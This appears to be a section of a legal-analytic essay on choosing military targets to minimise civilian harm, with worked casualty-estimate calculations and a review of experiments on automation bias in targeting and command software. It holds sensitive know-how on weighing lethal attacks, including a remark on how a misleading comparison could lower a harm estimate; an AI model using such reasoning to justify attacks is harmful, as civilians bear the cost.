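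Scores for military value have the same weakness. Staff are most likely to have overestimated the value of the targets with the highest scores. This is a problem for the sliding scale that Schmitt and Schauss propose, because it would allow the most doubt about those same targets.

### Pulling the estimates towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence to combine with what was already known. In the simplest version, the operator or an analyst moves each estimate towards the average harm from attacks on comparable targets, and moves the least reliable estimates furthest:

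*c* = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*a*, where *w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

Here *x* is the original estimate, *a* is the average for comparable targets, and *c* is the corrected estimate. *s* is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate, and *t* is the standard deviation of the true harm across comparable targets. An exact estimate has a weight *w* of 1 and doesn't change. If comparable targets hardly differ, *w* is close to 0 and the corrected estimate is close to the average. That would be right for the five stretches, whose true figures are all 4.

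Suppose instead that attacks on rural track cause 4 casualties on average, and that the true figure varies between places with a standard deviation of 2. An analyst has used an old map to estimate 1.5 casualties for a northern stretch, with an error of 4. The estimate for a southern stretch, which a drone has watched for a week, is 2.5, with an error of 1.

For the northern stretch, *w* is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the corrected figure is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.5. For the southern stretch, *w* is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the corrected figure is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. The northern stretch looked safer only because less was known about it, and after the correction the southern stretch ranks as the safer of the two.

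When all the estimates in a group are equally reliable and share the same average, the correction changes the figures but not their order, so the operator would choose the same stretch of track with or without it. The operator still needs the corrected figures to judge whether the attack is proportionate and to compare that stretch with a target outside the group, such as the bridge.

The method depends on *a* and *t*, which have to come from investigations of earlier attacks. If an army rarely looks for civilian casualties afterwards, its average will be too low, and the correction will pull high estimates down towards a false figure. Choosing the wrong comparison causes a similar error. The average for rural track is no use for estimating harm at a station in a town, but someone who wanted to attack the station could use it to lower the estimate from 6.2 to 5.

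Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this kind in simulations and at Meta. It reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But a company like Meta can measure results repeatedly, while an army may never learn how many people were in a building it destroyed. An operator without good records can at least recheck a surprisingly low estimate before relying on it.

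### Expected harm and worst plausible harm

An option with the lowest average may also have the worst possible outcome. For example, two more stretches of track might lie beside a farm and a village hall. An attack near the farm would hurt between two and four people on any night, and three on average. An attack near the hall would hurt nobody on the 19 nights out of 20 when the hall is empty, but 40 people on the night it holds a meeting, which makes the average two.

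| Stretch of track | Expected harm | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the farm | 3 | 4 |
| Beside the village hall | 2 | 40 |

The hall is the better choice by expected harm and the farm is the better choice by worst plausible harm.

The best argument for minimizing expected harm is that it leads to fewer casualties over many attacks. If an army faced this choice 100 times, attacking beside the hall would hurt about 200 people and attacking beside the farm about 300. Always avoiding the worst case would prevent rare disasters but hurt about 100 more people overall.

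One argument for looking at the worst case is that people are bad at estimating rare events. The two stretches have the same expected harm if the chance of a meeting is 7.5%, and it would take a lot of watching to tell 7.5% from 5%. A disaster may also do harm that a count of casualties misses. Forty wounded people arriving at once could overwhelm a small hospital that could have treated the same number over several months.

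Lawyers disagree about how to count such a risk under the proportionality rule. Schmitt and Schauss describe a split among the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on the law of cyber operations. The majority held that an attacker either expects a harm and counts it in full, or regards it as speculative and leaves it out, so the hall's figure would be either 40 or zero. A minority thought less likely harm should count for less. The experts behind a manual on air and missile warfare counted only harm that was more likely than not, which would exclude a 5% chance.

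Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, so they would count the 40 people at the hall as roughly two. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would restrict attackers too much, while leaving it out would ignore a real risk to civilians. Weighting harm by its likelihood also seems best for the target selection rule, because that rule is about "danger", which ordinarily depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

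Expected harm therefore seems the right basis for the choice, with the worst plausible harm shown alongside it. When the two measures favor different targets, the operator should check how large an error in the probability would reverse the ranking. If a small error would reverse it, expected harm alone is a weak reason to prefer the hall.

### When waiting is the best option

The operator may not have to settle that argument for the village hall if someone can check it just before the attack. If the hall is empty, as it is 19 times out of 20, the army cuts the track there and hurts nobody. If people are inside, the army attacks beside the farm instead. The expected harm is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 3, or 0.15, compared with 2 for the best choice without checking. This is also lower than the bridge's 1.2, so checking first makes the track a better target than the bridge.

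The check doesn't have to be perfect. If the observer missed one meeting in ten, the expected harm would be about 0.3.

Waiting for new evidence is worthwhile when it could change the decision, is likely to arrive in time, and would spare civilians enough harm to justify the delay. Evidence about the warehouse could change the decision because it could show that the building is not a lawful target. If it confirmed that the ammunition is there, the expected harm would fall from 3.5 to 0.5, not counting any harm from a second explosion. The army could then consider attacking the warehouse separately, but not as a substitute for attacking the bridge.

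Another day of watching the bridge might be much less useful. If it could only move the bridge's figure from 1.2 to somewhere between 1 and 1.5, the bridge would stay ahead of the station, even at the station's quieter hour, and the day would be better spent watching the village hall.

What is lost by waiting depends on events the screen doesn't show. If a battle is a week away, each day of waiting lets more supplies through, and after several days the attack may no longer be worth making. Waiting can also endanger civilians, for instance if the target is a launcher firing at a town. Haque would sometimes accept a reasonable belief that someone is an insurgent leader as enough for an attack, but only if the attacker cannot feasibly wait for better evidence.

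Experts at the ICRC meeting discussed a planned assault on a historic fort far from the front, where 30 to 40 enemy soldiers were resting. The attackers expected a dozen civilian casualties. One expert recommended studying who used the fort and when, because the attack did not seem vitally urgent. A ranked list can hide the option of waiting to learn more, since it shows only things to attack.

### Risk to the attacker's own forces

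We have assumed so far that attacking the bridge is no more dangerous to the army than attacking the station. Suppose instead that air defences protect only the bridge, and that an aircraft with a crew of two has a 2% chance of being shot down while attacking it. Must the operator still choose the bridge?

On the strict reading of the American manual that Watts gave in Just Security, greater risk to the attacker's forces makes two options unequal, so the attacker need not choose the less harmful one. Some writers go further and say the law never requires attackers to accept more risk to spare civilians. Schmitt and Schauss call that position extreme. They treat danger to the attacker's forces as one factor in whether a precaution is feasible, and apply the same test to the choice of target. An attacker need not accept a very dangerous mission to avoid slightly more civilian harm, but must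 take the precaution unless its military disadvantage is excessive compared with the harm it would avoid.

In this case, choosing the bridge would add a 2% risk to the lives of the two crew members, or 0.04 expected deaths, and would spare five expected civilian casualties. Even someone who gave the crew's lives much more weight would find it hard to call that added risk excessive.

A much greater danger could also change the comparison by making the attack less likely to work. If the aircraft had only an even chance of reaching the bridge, the expected delay would fall from six days to three. Schmitt and Schauss discount an advantage by the chance of achieving it, so the bridge would offer about half as much as the station. As with the crossing, the advantages might no longer be similar. The operator should count such a risk only once. Using it both to reduce the bridge's advantage and to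 call the choice impossible would exaggerate the case for the station.

If the operator chooses the station, the attack must still be proportionate. Experts disagree about whether the crew's safety can help justify it. Most experts at the ICRC meeting accepted that protecting troops already under fire can be part of an attack's military advantage. Many rejected this idea for attacks planned in advance, because an army could protect its soldiers even better by not attacking. They also saw a risk of manipulation, since a commander could justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger.

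A few experts would count the safety of the attacker's forces in any attack, but one of them set a limit. In that expert's example, destroying a target would justify at most five civilian deaths. Flying high rather than low would keep the pilot out of danger but kill seven civilians instead of five. The expert held that the attacker could not count the pilot's safety as part of the military advantage to justify the two extra deaths.

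Geiss (2012), in *The Principle of Proportionality*, distinguishes a real threat from a hypothetical one. Destroying a tank that is firing at soldiers both removes the tank and protects the soldiers, so it offers a greater advantage than destroying the same tank as it drives through a village. But according to the ICRC's account of this argument, the safety gained by choosing one method over another is too remote to be a concrete and direct advantage, because it exists only in comparison with a more dangerous attack that may never happen.

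That objection is weaker under the target selection rule, which is for comparing attacks that have not happened. The army can therefore reasonably consider the crew's safety when deciding whether the bridge is a real alternative, and still leave it out when deciding whether six casualties at the station are excessive. If the bridge is too dangerous and the casualties at the station would be excessive without counting the crew's safety, the army may attack neither.

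## How ranked lists and recommendations change operators' choices

The operator in the invented case ignored the software's ordering of the targets and chose the road bridge. Ignoring the order is harder in front of a real screen, where people see it before they have compared the targets. Since about 1990, psychologists and engineers have used simulated command tasks to study how ranked lists and recommendations affect decisions.

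Information support gathers or organises evidence and leaves the conclusion to the person, for example by showing how many army lorries crossed the bridge last night. Decision support supplies a conclusion about what to do, for example by putting the rail station at the top of a list or recommending an attack on it. Sharkey warns that hurried people will take the first entry on a ranked list. This is a prediction about decision support, and few experiments come close to testing it.

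### Ranking missiles for a new target

The US Navy planned a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should rank the available missiles when a new target appeared. The target was fixed, so participants chose only which missile to send.

Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia took part after about 90 minutes of training and a quiz that six others failed. Each student solved two problems on paper while a fellow student timed them. A printed table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. For one problem, the table also marked three candidates with circles shaded from white (poor fit) to black (best fit). Both versions of the table showed every candidate, so they differed only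 in the ranking. The ranking was wrong for half the students, because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. They were not clearly more accurate (*p* = 0.22), perhaps because half of them had a wrong ranking and their mistakes offset the others' gains. Students with a wrong ranking gave fewer correct answers than students with a right one (*p* = 0.024).

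Cummings and Guerlain accept that this doesn't prove the ranking caused the errors. The students with a wrong ranking had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may have made their problem harder even without the circles. Comparing a wrong ranking with no ranking on the same problem would help settle this, but they don't report such a comparison. They also used a statistical test meant for paired answers from the same people, although the two groups seem to have been different students. As a precaution, they left the ranking out of their next prototype. The software would still remove missiles that could not reach the target, but the controller would compare the rest unaided.

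### When the advice is wrong

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) directly compared status information with recommendations. Their participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decided whether to engage them. Some saw the software's assessment of each aircraft's status, such as hostile or friendly, some saw a recommendation to engage or hold fire, and some saw both. Wrong output harmed decisions least among participants who saw only the status.

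In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four types of decision support at two levels of reliability. Eighteen people matched friendly units with enemy targets, sometimes alone and sometimes with one type of support. One type only organised the information. The other three offered a list of possible pairings, a shortlist, or a single best choice.

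People decided faster with reliable support, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than when they worked alone. At the higher level of reliability, the software's errors reduced accuracy more under all three types of decision support than under information support. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the loss was greatest when the software offered a single best choice. At the lower level of reliability, wrong information also reduced accuracy.

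Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern in 2001 among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped pilots when they were right and left them worse off than having no aid when they were wrong. Wrong output did more damage when it came with a recommendation. Pilots followed the recommendation even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

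The usual explanation is that operators rely on a recommendation instead of searching for evidence. If the lorry count for the bridge is missing, the operator still has to reach a conclusion and may notice the gap or look at the pictures instead. If the count is wrong, other evidence may expose the error. But if the screen recommends the station, the operator already has an answer and less reason to look for the train timetable.

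Poor information support can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, attributes the mistake partly to a display that did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out themselves during combat by comparing readings taken at different times, and they thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Information support leaves the person to draw the conclusion, so it works only if they can do so in the time available.

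### Checking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues tested the explanation by recording what people checked. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that sometimes developed faults, such as a leaking valve. They had to diagnose each fault and order the right repair while doing two smaller tasks.

The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second received a diagnosis from the software, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of suitable actions. For the last group, the software carried out the whole response once the student had approved it. After a practice block without software, the three supported groups worked through 18 faults with a correct diagnosis and then met one with a wrong diagnosis. They had been trained to check a diagnosis, and the researchers had warned them that the software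 could fail.

The supported groups diagnosed almost every fault correctly when the advice was correct, compared with about 91% for the group without support. When the advice for one fault was wrong, 18 of the 42 supported students followed it, while only one of the 14 students without support got that fault wrong.

The type of support made little difference to this result. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when they had only the diagnosis, seven when they also had a list of actions, and five when the software would carry out the response. With 14 students in each group, chance could easily hide a real difference. Even the simplest type of support supplied a conclusion, unlike a table of lorry counts. A label on a target list, such as "ammunition store", is also a conclusion, so an operator who avoids recommendations about what to attack may still accept the software's label for a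 building.

The logs also show that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake, so the recommendation had not simply replaced their search. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people keep checking but stop thinking about what they find.

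Checking also declined when it took more work. Students opened almost 98% of the necessary readings when a fault needed only two, but completed about 91% of the steps when they also had to adjust the system to test the diagnosis. Most of the skipped steps were in the group whose software would carry out the response. An operator considering the rail station might similarly look at a picture of the freight wagons, which is easy, but not find out how many passengers will be on the platform, which takes more work and matters more for estimating harm.

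### How experience changes the bias

In a further experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the software that carried out the response after approval. They varied how many correct diagnoses students saw before a final, wrong one, and whether students had already seen the software fail once. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
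|---|---|---|
| No failure seen | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure seen | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had seen a failure, 2 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had not. There were only 11 errors in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly change the result, but the experiment took only hours, and operators may use a system for years.

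After an early failure, students' trust in the software fell sharply and then slowly recovered as it worked properly again, but they still checked about 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. An operator who says they trust the software again may therefore still be checking it.

The researchers questioned the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings, 4 had opened them but could not correctly recall what they showed, and 1 had understood that the readings contradicted the software's diagnosis but followed it anyway. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened all the evidence against it. A record that an operator opened the right files is therefore weak evidence that the operator considered them.

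The students could learn from a failure because a warning light in the simulation stayed red when they ordered the wrong repair. An operator who chooses the station over the bridge gets no such signal, because either attack may succeed and nobody sees how many people an attack on the bridge would have hurt. After years of recommendations that seemed good, the operator could be like the students who had never seen the software fail.

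How people first learn about a system can also affect how they use it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, studied 60 people who worked with an AI agent in a fast-paced surveillance simulation. Some first read documentation about the agent, some trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. Those who read the documentation adopted effective strategies fastest but became so risk-averse that it lowered their scores. Those who trained with the agent experimented more but said they understood its workings less well. Scores lowered by caution are hard to interpret, since caution that loses points in a game might protect civilians in a real operation.

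### When advice is still worth having

Wrong advice can do a lot of damage and the software can still improve decisions overall. Suppose that *r* is the share of recommendations that are right. People choose correctly with probability *a* when the advice is right, *b* when it is wrong, and *m* when they have no advice. Their overall accuracy with the software is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so the advice helps if

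*r* > (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the experiment with 56 students, *a* was about 1 and *m* about 0.91. Of the 42 students who received the wrong diagnosis, 24 rejected it, which makes *b* about 0.57 if all 24 then found the right fault. With these values, the software helps if it is right more than 79% of the time. It was right for 18 of 19 faults, so it raised overall accuracy from about 91% to about 98%.

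The threshold is only a guide. If the software failed more often, people would probably check it more carefully, and *b* would rise. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although one wrong choice of target may hurt nobody and another may hurt dozens of people.

A list ranked by military value raises a different problem if the operator treats its first entry as advice about the least-harm option. Here, *r* is how often the most valuable target is also the least-harm option. In the invented case, they are different targets. If the two coincided in half of all lists, and people behaved as the students did, they would find the least-harm option about 79% of the time with the ranking and 91% without it. Those percentages come from a life-support simulation and can't predict what operators would do, but they show how a ranking that is accurate about military value could make people less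 likely to find the least-harm option.

### Time pressure

People short of time can work faster, focus on what seems most important, or ignore some information. Earlier research found that they tend to ignore the details they consider less important first. If a screen presents military value as the main measure and civilian harm as a secondary one, a hurried operator may well ignore civilian harm.

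Operators can also ask the software to do more of the work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied this in a strike-planning simulation (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). They analysed results from 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assigned missiles to missions that others had already planned. Participants could make the assignments themselves or ask the software for a plan. The software's plan always met the basic requirements but was usually not the best available.

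Each participant planned two strikes, with five minutes for each. In one of them, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds that participants would use the software were twice as high for this strike (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If half the participants would have used the software without the added pressure, doubled odds would mean that two-thirds used it under pressure.

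The pressure did not significantly change the quality of the plans or how participants worked. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild, or that extra help from the software made up for it. With 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. Some participants said afterwards that they had been too flustered to use the software, although they later realised it would have helped. The participant with the best result under pressure accepted the software's plan as good enough, then improved it by changing the assignments of two missiles.

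The experiment supports the view that people turn to software when time is short. It doesn't show whether they then accept bad advice, because the software's suggestions always met the basic requirements and participants had no serious error to catch. Cummings argues that automation bias is especially troublesome under time pressure in command and control. That seems likely, since the students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiments did so by slowing down, but testing it would require giving wrong advice to people in a hurry.

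### What the US Air Force trials add

The older experiments used software that offered a handful of options, while newer tools can generate hundreds in minutes. The US Air Force has tested such tools since 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies work beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during an operation, and build tools for them in about two weeks.

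Three accounts contain most of the published figures for 2025: the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*; the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025); and Henley's Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
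| DASH 1 | Battle management decisions | Average decision time fell sevenfold | No figure |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to identified targets | Software took under 10 seconds | About as accurate as people; 70% of recommendations valid in one case |
| DASH 3 | Planning courses of action | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of options valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

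These are large gains in speed, but sources differ on the details. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the trials, said that software in DASH 2 took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. But *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs that team, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. Claude also said that the software produced 10 options for every three from people, while the official account reports 30 times as many. The officers may have been describing different tools or measures.

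Claude added that not all the options were workable. In one example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The Department of War reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%, but operators in that trial had to work with the unchanged version.

The most striking comparison, 97% against 48%, is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The best of several scores tends to overstate how good that tool is, just as the lowest of several harm estimates tends to be too low. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the trial deliberately put operators under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience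 of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the company behind the best tool had converted all of it into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Ranking also matters more when tools produce as many options as they did in the trials. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. Someone who spent a minute on each would need five hours to examine the options for a single problem. Collins reports that the software ranked every recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. That ranking largely determines which options anyone reads, so a less harmful option in 200th place would probably go unread.

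Two more trials followed in May and July 2026. After the May trial, which was larger, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was not finished. For the July trial, companies built tools to "automate target action recommendations", according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) mentions data on operators' workload but gives no figures for speed or errors.

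The DASH figures cover how quickly the software produced options and how many were valid, but not how often operators accepted an invalid one. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the trials, told the Dayton Daily News that people and machines together will outperform either alone, but the figures don't yet show that. The older experiments suggest that a team can do worse than a person working alone when the operator accepts invalid options.

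### No experiment scored civilian harm

None of these experiments or trials reported how much civilian harm participants' choices would have caused. Cummings and Guerlain recorded whether students picked the right missile and how long they took, and Rovira and colleagues measured the speed and accuracy of decisions. Boussemart and colleagues scored how many missions had a suitable missile. The Air Force judged options by whether they were "viable and tactically valid", and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this included danger to civilians. Other work, such as *What is Human in Judgment?*, asks people to identify a single aircraft rather than choose between targets.

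The closest measure of this effect comes from Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), which compared four levels of automated support. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. At the highest level of support, the software acted by itself unless the participant intervened. Participants with this support did best on several measures, but their drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A headquarters that looked only at the other measures would have chosen this version despite those mistakes.

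More help did not always improve performance, either. People did worst with a version that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. They tried to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones and became overwhelmed.

Friendly targets are not civilians, and hitting one by mistake is different from knowingly choosing the more harmful of two lawful targets. People who believe that lives depend on their choice might also check more carefully than students assigning missiles on paper. Cummings fears the opposite, that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" and distance people from the consequences of their actions. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. About 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% when the person was out of sight. Those experiments support her point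 about distance but did not test whether a computer's recommendation adds to that distance.

An experiment could measure how ranking affects civilian harm by giving all participants the same verified targets and casualty estimates, but listing the station first for half of them and the bridge first for the rest. Suppose 30% chose the station when it was first and 10% when it was not. Putting the station first would then have led an extra 20% of participants to choose it. Because the station's expected harm is five casualties higher than the bridge's, this would add an average of one expected casualty per decision.

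## Who follows wrong advice and who rejects right advice

Researchers can test whether advice changes people's judgement by asking them to identify a target before and after they receive advice that may be wrong. People show automation bias when they give up a right answer because of wrong advice. If they keep a wrong answer despite right advice, they may be showing algorithm aversion or may simply be confident.

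### Cadets and the public on the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers used only people from the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

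After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten aircraft under time limits. The first five were easier, with ten seconds for each and the features only partly hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

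The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, a statistically clear difference. Cadets rejected right AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, nearly the same rate.

These percentages are easy to misread because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. The cadets made 2,360 judgements, half of them in easier rounds, and 44% of judgements came with AI advice. That gives about 519 easier trials with AI advice, close to the published total of 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the published 1,592.

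The advice was wrong in about half the trials, so the rate of following wrong advice in those trials is about twice the rate across all trials. A regression in the same paper, limited to the trials with wrong advice, gives adjusted rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and beliefs about AI.

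| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of rounds with right AI advice (approximate) | 89% | 90% |

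It's hard to believe that people refused good advice nine times out of ten. The count probably includes everyone who kept their answer after right advice, even if that answer was already right. A cadet who answered "enemy", learned that the algorithm agreed and stayed with "enemy" would then count as averse to algorithms. The figures don't really support the paper's conclusions that aversion was more common than automation bias and about equally common in both groups.

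The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. The correction assumes that each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and that nobody abandoned an answer the advice supported. In every 100 rounds with right advice, cadets would then have started with 23 wrong answers and corrected about 11, while the public would have started with 48 and corrected about 10. Cadets would therefore have rejected right advice about half the time when their first answer was wrong, and the public about four times in five.

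The same correction widens the gap for wrong advice, which can mislead only people who start out right. Cadets would have followed it in about 8 of 77 such cases (11%), and the public in about 18 of 52 (35%). None of these corrected figures is reliable, because the real rounds were harder than the practice. But they show that two nearly identical rates of "rejection" could hide a large difference in the cadets' favour.

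### Whether training explains the difference

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at using advice, though they accept that their study can't prove it. Other differences could also explain the result. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after nearly three more years of experience with AI. West Point also selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, against 36% of the public sample. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks, and the volunteers may have been unusually careful.

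In the regression, knowledge of AI, beliefs about AI and practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is another reason to doubt that lessons about AI protected the cadets. If they had, people who knew more about AI should probably have done better, although a short questionnaire could miss the effect. A general habit of checking, learned in military training or long before, would explain the results equally well. Testing cadets before and after a course on AI, or teaching the course to a random half of them, would help show whether such lessons protect them.

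The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the description mentioned extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when it said these were unfinished. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public sample hardly responded to either the testing description or the type of adviser. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was just as likely to be wrong. An operator who trusts a system because of its test record likewise depends on whoever ran the tests.

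The study covers only one form of automation bias. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so the study couldn't test whether people overlook something a system fails to flag. The task also included no civilians, even imaginary ones.

### The nine-country study

The public sample came from a larger survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

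The results followed the predicted curve, though it was shallow. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Three-quarters of the roughly 9,000 participants scored below about 0.31 on this scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 got both knowledge questions fully right.

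The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring good judgement. It covers people who had done badly in practice and then changed an answer on AI advice, and separates changes from wrong to right from changes from right to wrong. About half the changes were improvements among those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. People with more background in AI thus seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the advice.

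The survey also offers mixed evidence on algorithm aversion, a dislike of algorithms as such. People followed an AI less often than a human with the same description when both had extensive testing and training, but more often when both were still in training. Apparently people expect a half-trained human to be worse than a half-trained machine. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answer about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and about 24% for the well-trained human analyst, which suggests a mild preference for the human.

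### When people cannot check the answer

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that advice had a much stronger effect. They ran one experiment with 135 students and another with 423 people online, who all played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say from memory which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

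When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, and people almost always kept their answer when it agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly half as much, about 9 and 12 percentage points.

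These rates look far worse than those at West Point, partly because they count only the rounds in which the robot disagreed, while the West Point figures also include rounds in which people already agreed with the advice. The tasks also differed. At West Point, people could still check the aircraft against a guide, but here the symbol had disappeared, and participants rated their confidence at only about 55 out of 100. Participants who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident than those who kept their own.

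It is not foolish for someone with a faint memory of the pictures to defer to a robot that might have seen them better. But participants had no reason to think this robot was good at the task. It had told them it could be wrong, and they never learned whether it had been right. Those in the second experiment still rated it as more capable than themselves.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded to a physical robot much as they did to one on a screen. In the second experiment, people still changed their identification 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed a different answer in a text box. An ordinary targeting screen could therefore have a similar effect without imitating a person.

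People were more cautious about killing than about sparing. The odds that they would reverse their decision about using force were about twice as high if they had first identified enemies rather than civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice may persuade people to hold back more easily than to attack. Participants showed this caution even though they had been warned that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

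### When people ignore the advice

*Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes the classic form of algorithm aversion, which sets in after people have seen an AI make errors. The aircraft and drone experiments couldn't test this, because participants never saw the advice proved wrong.

Military trainees in an Australian study seemed to ignore software altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. The cadets watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those from object-recognition software. The labels made no significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly.

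The cadets could see the person, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. They made only one decision per clip, so nobody can tell who changed their mind. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It took place in August and September 2024, so the West Point study's claim to provide the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population needs some qualification.

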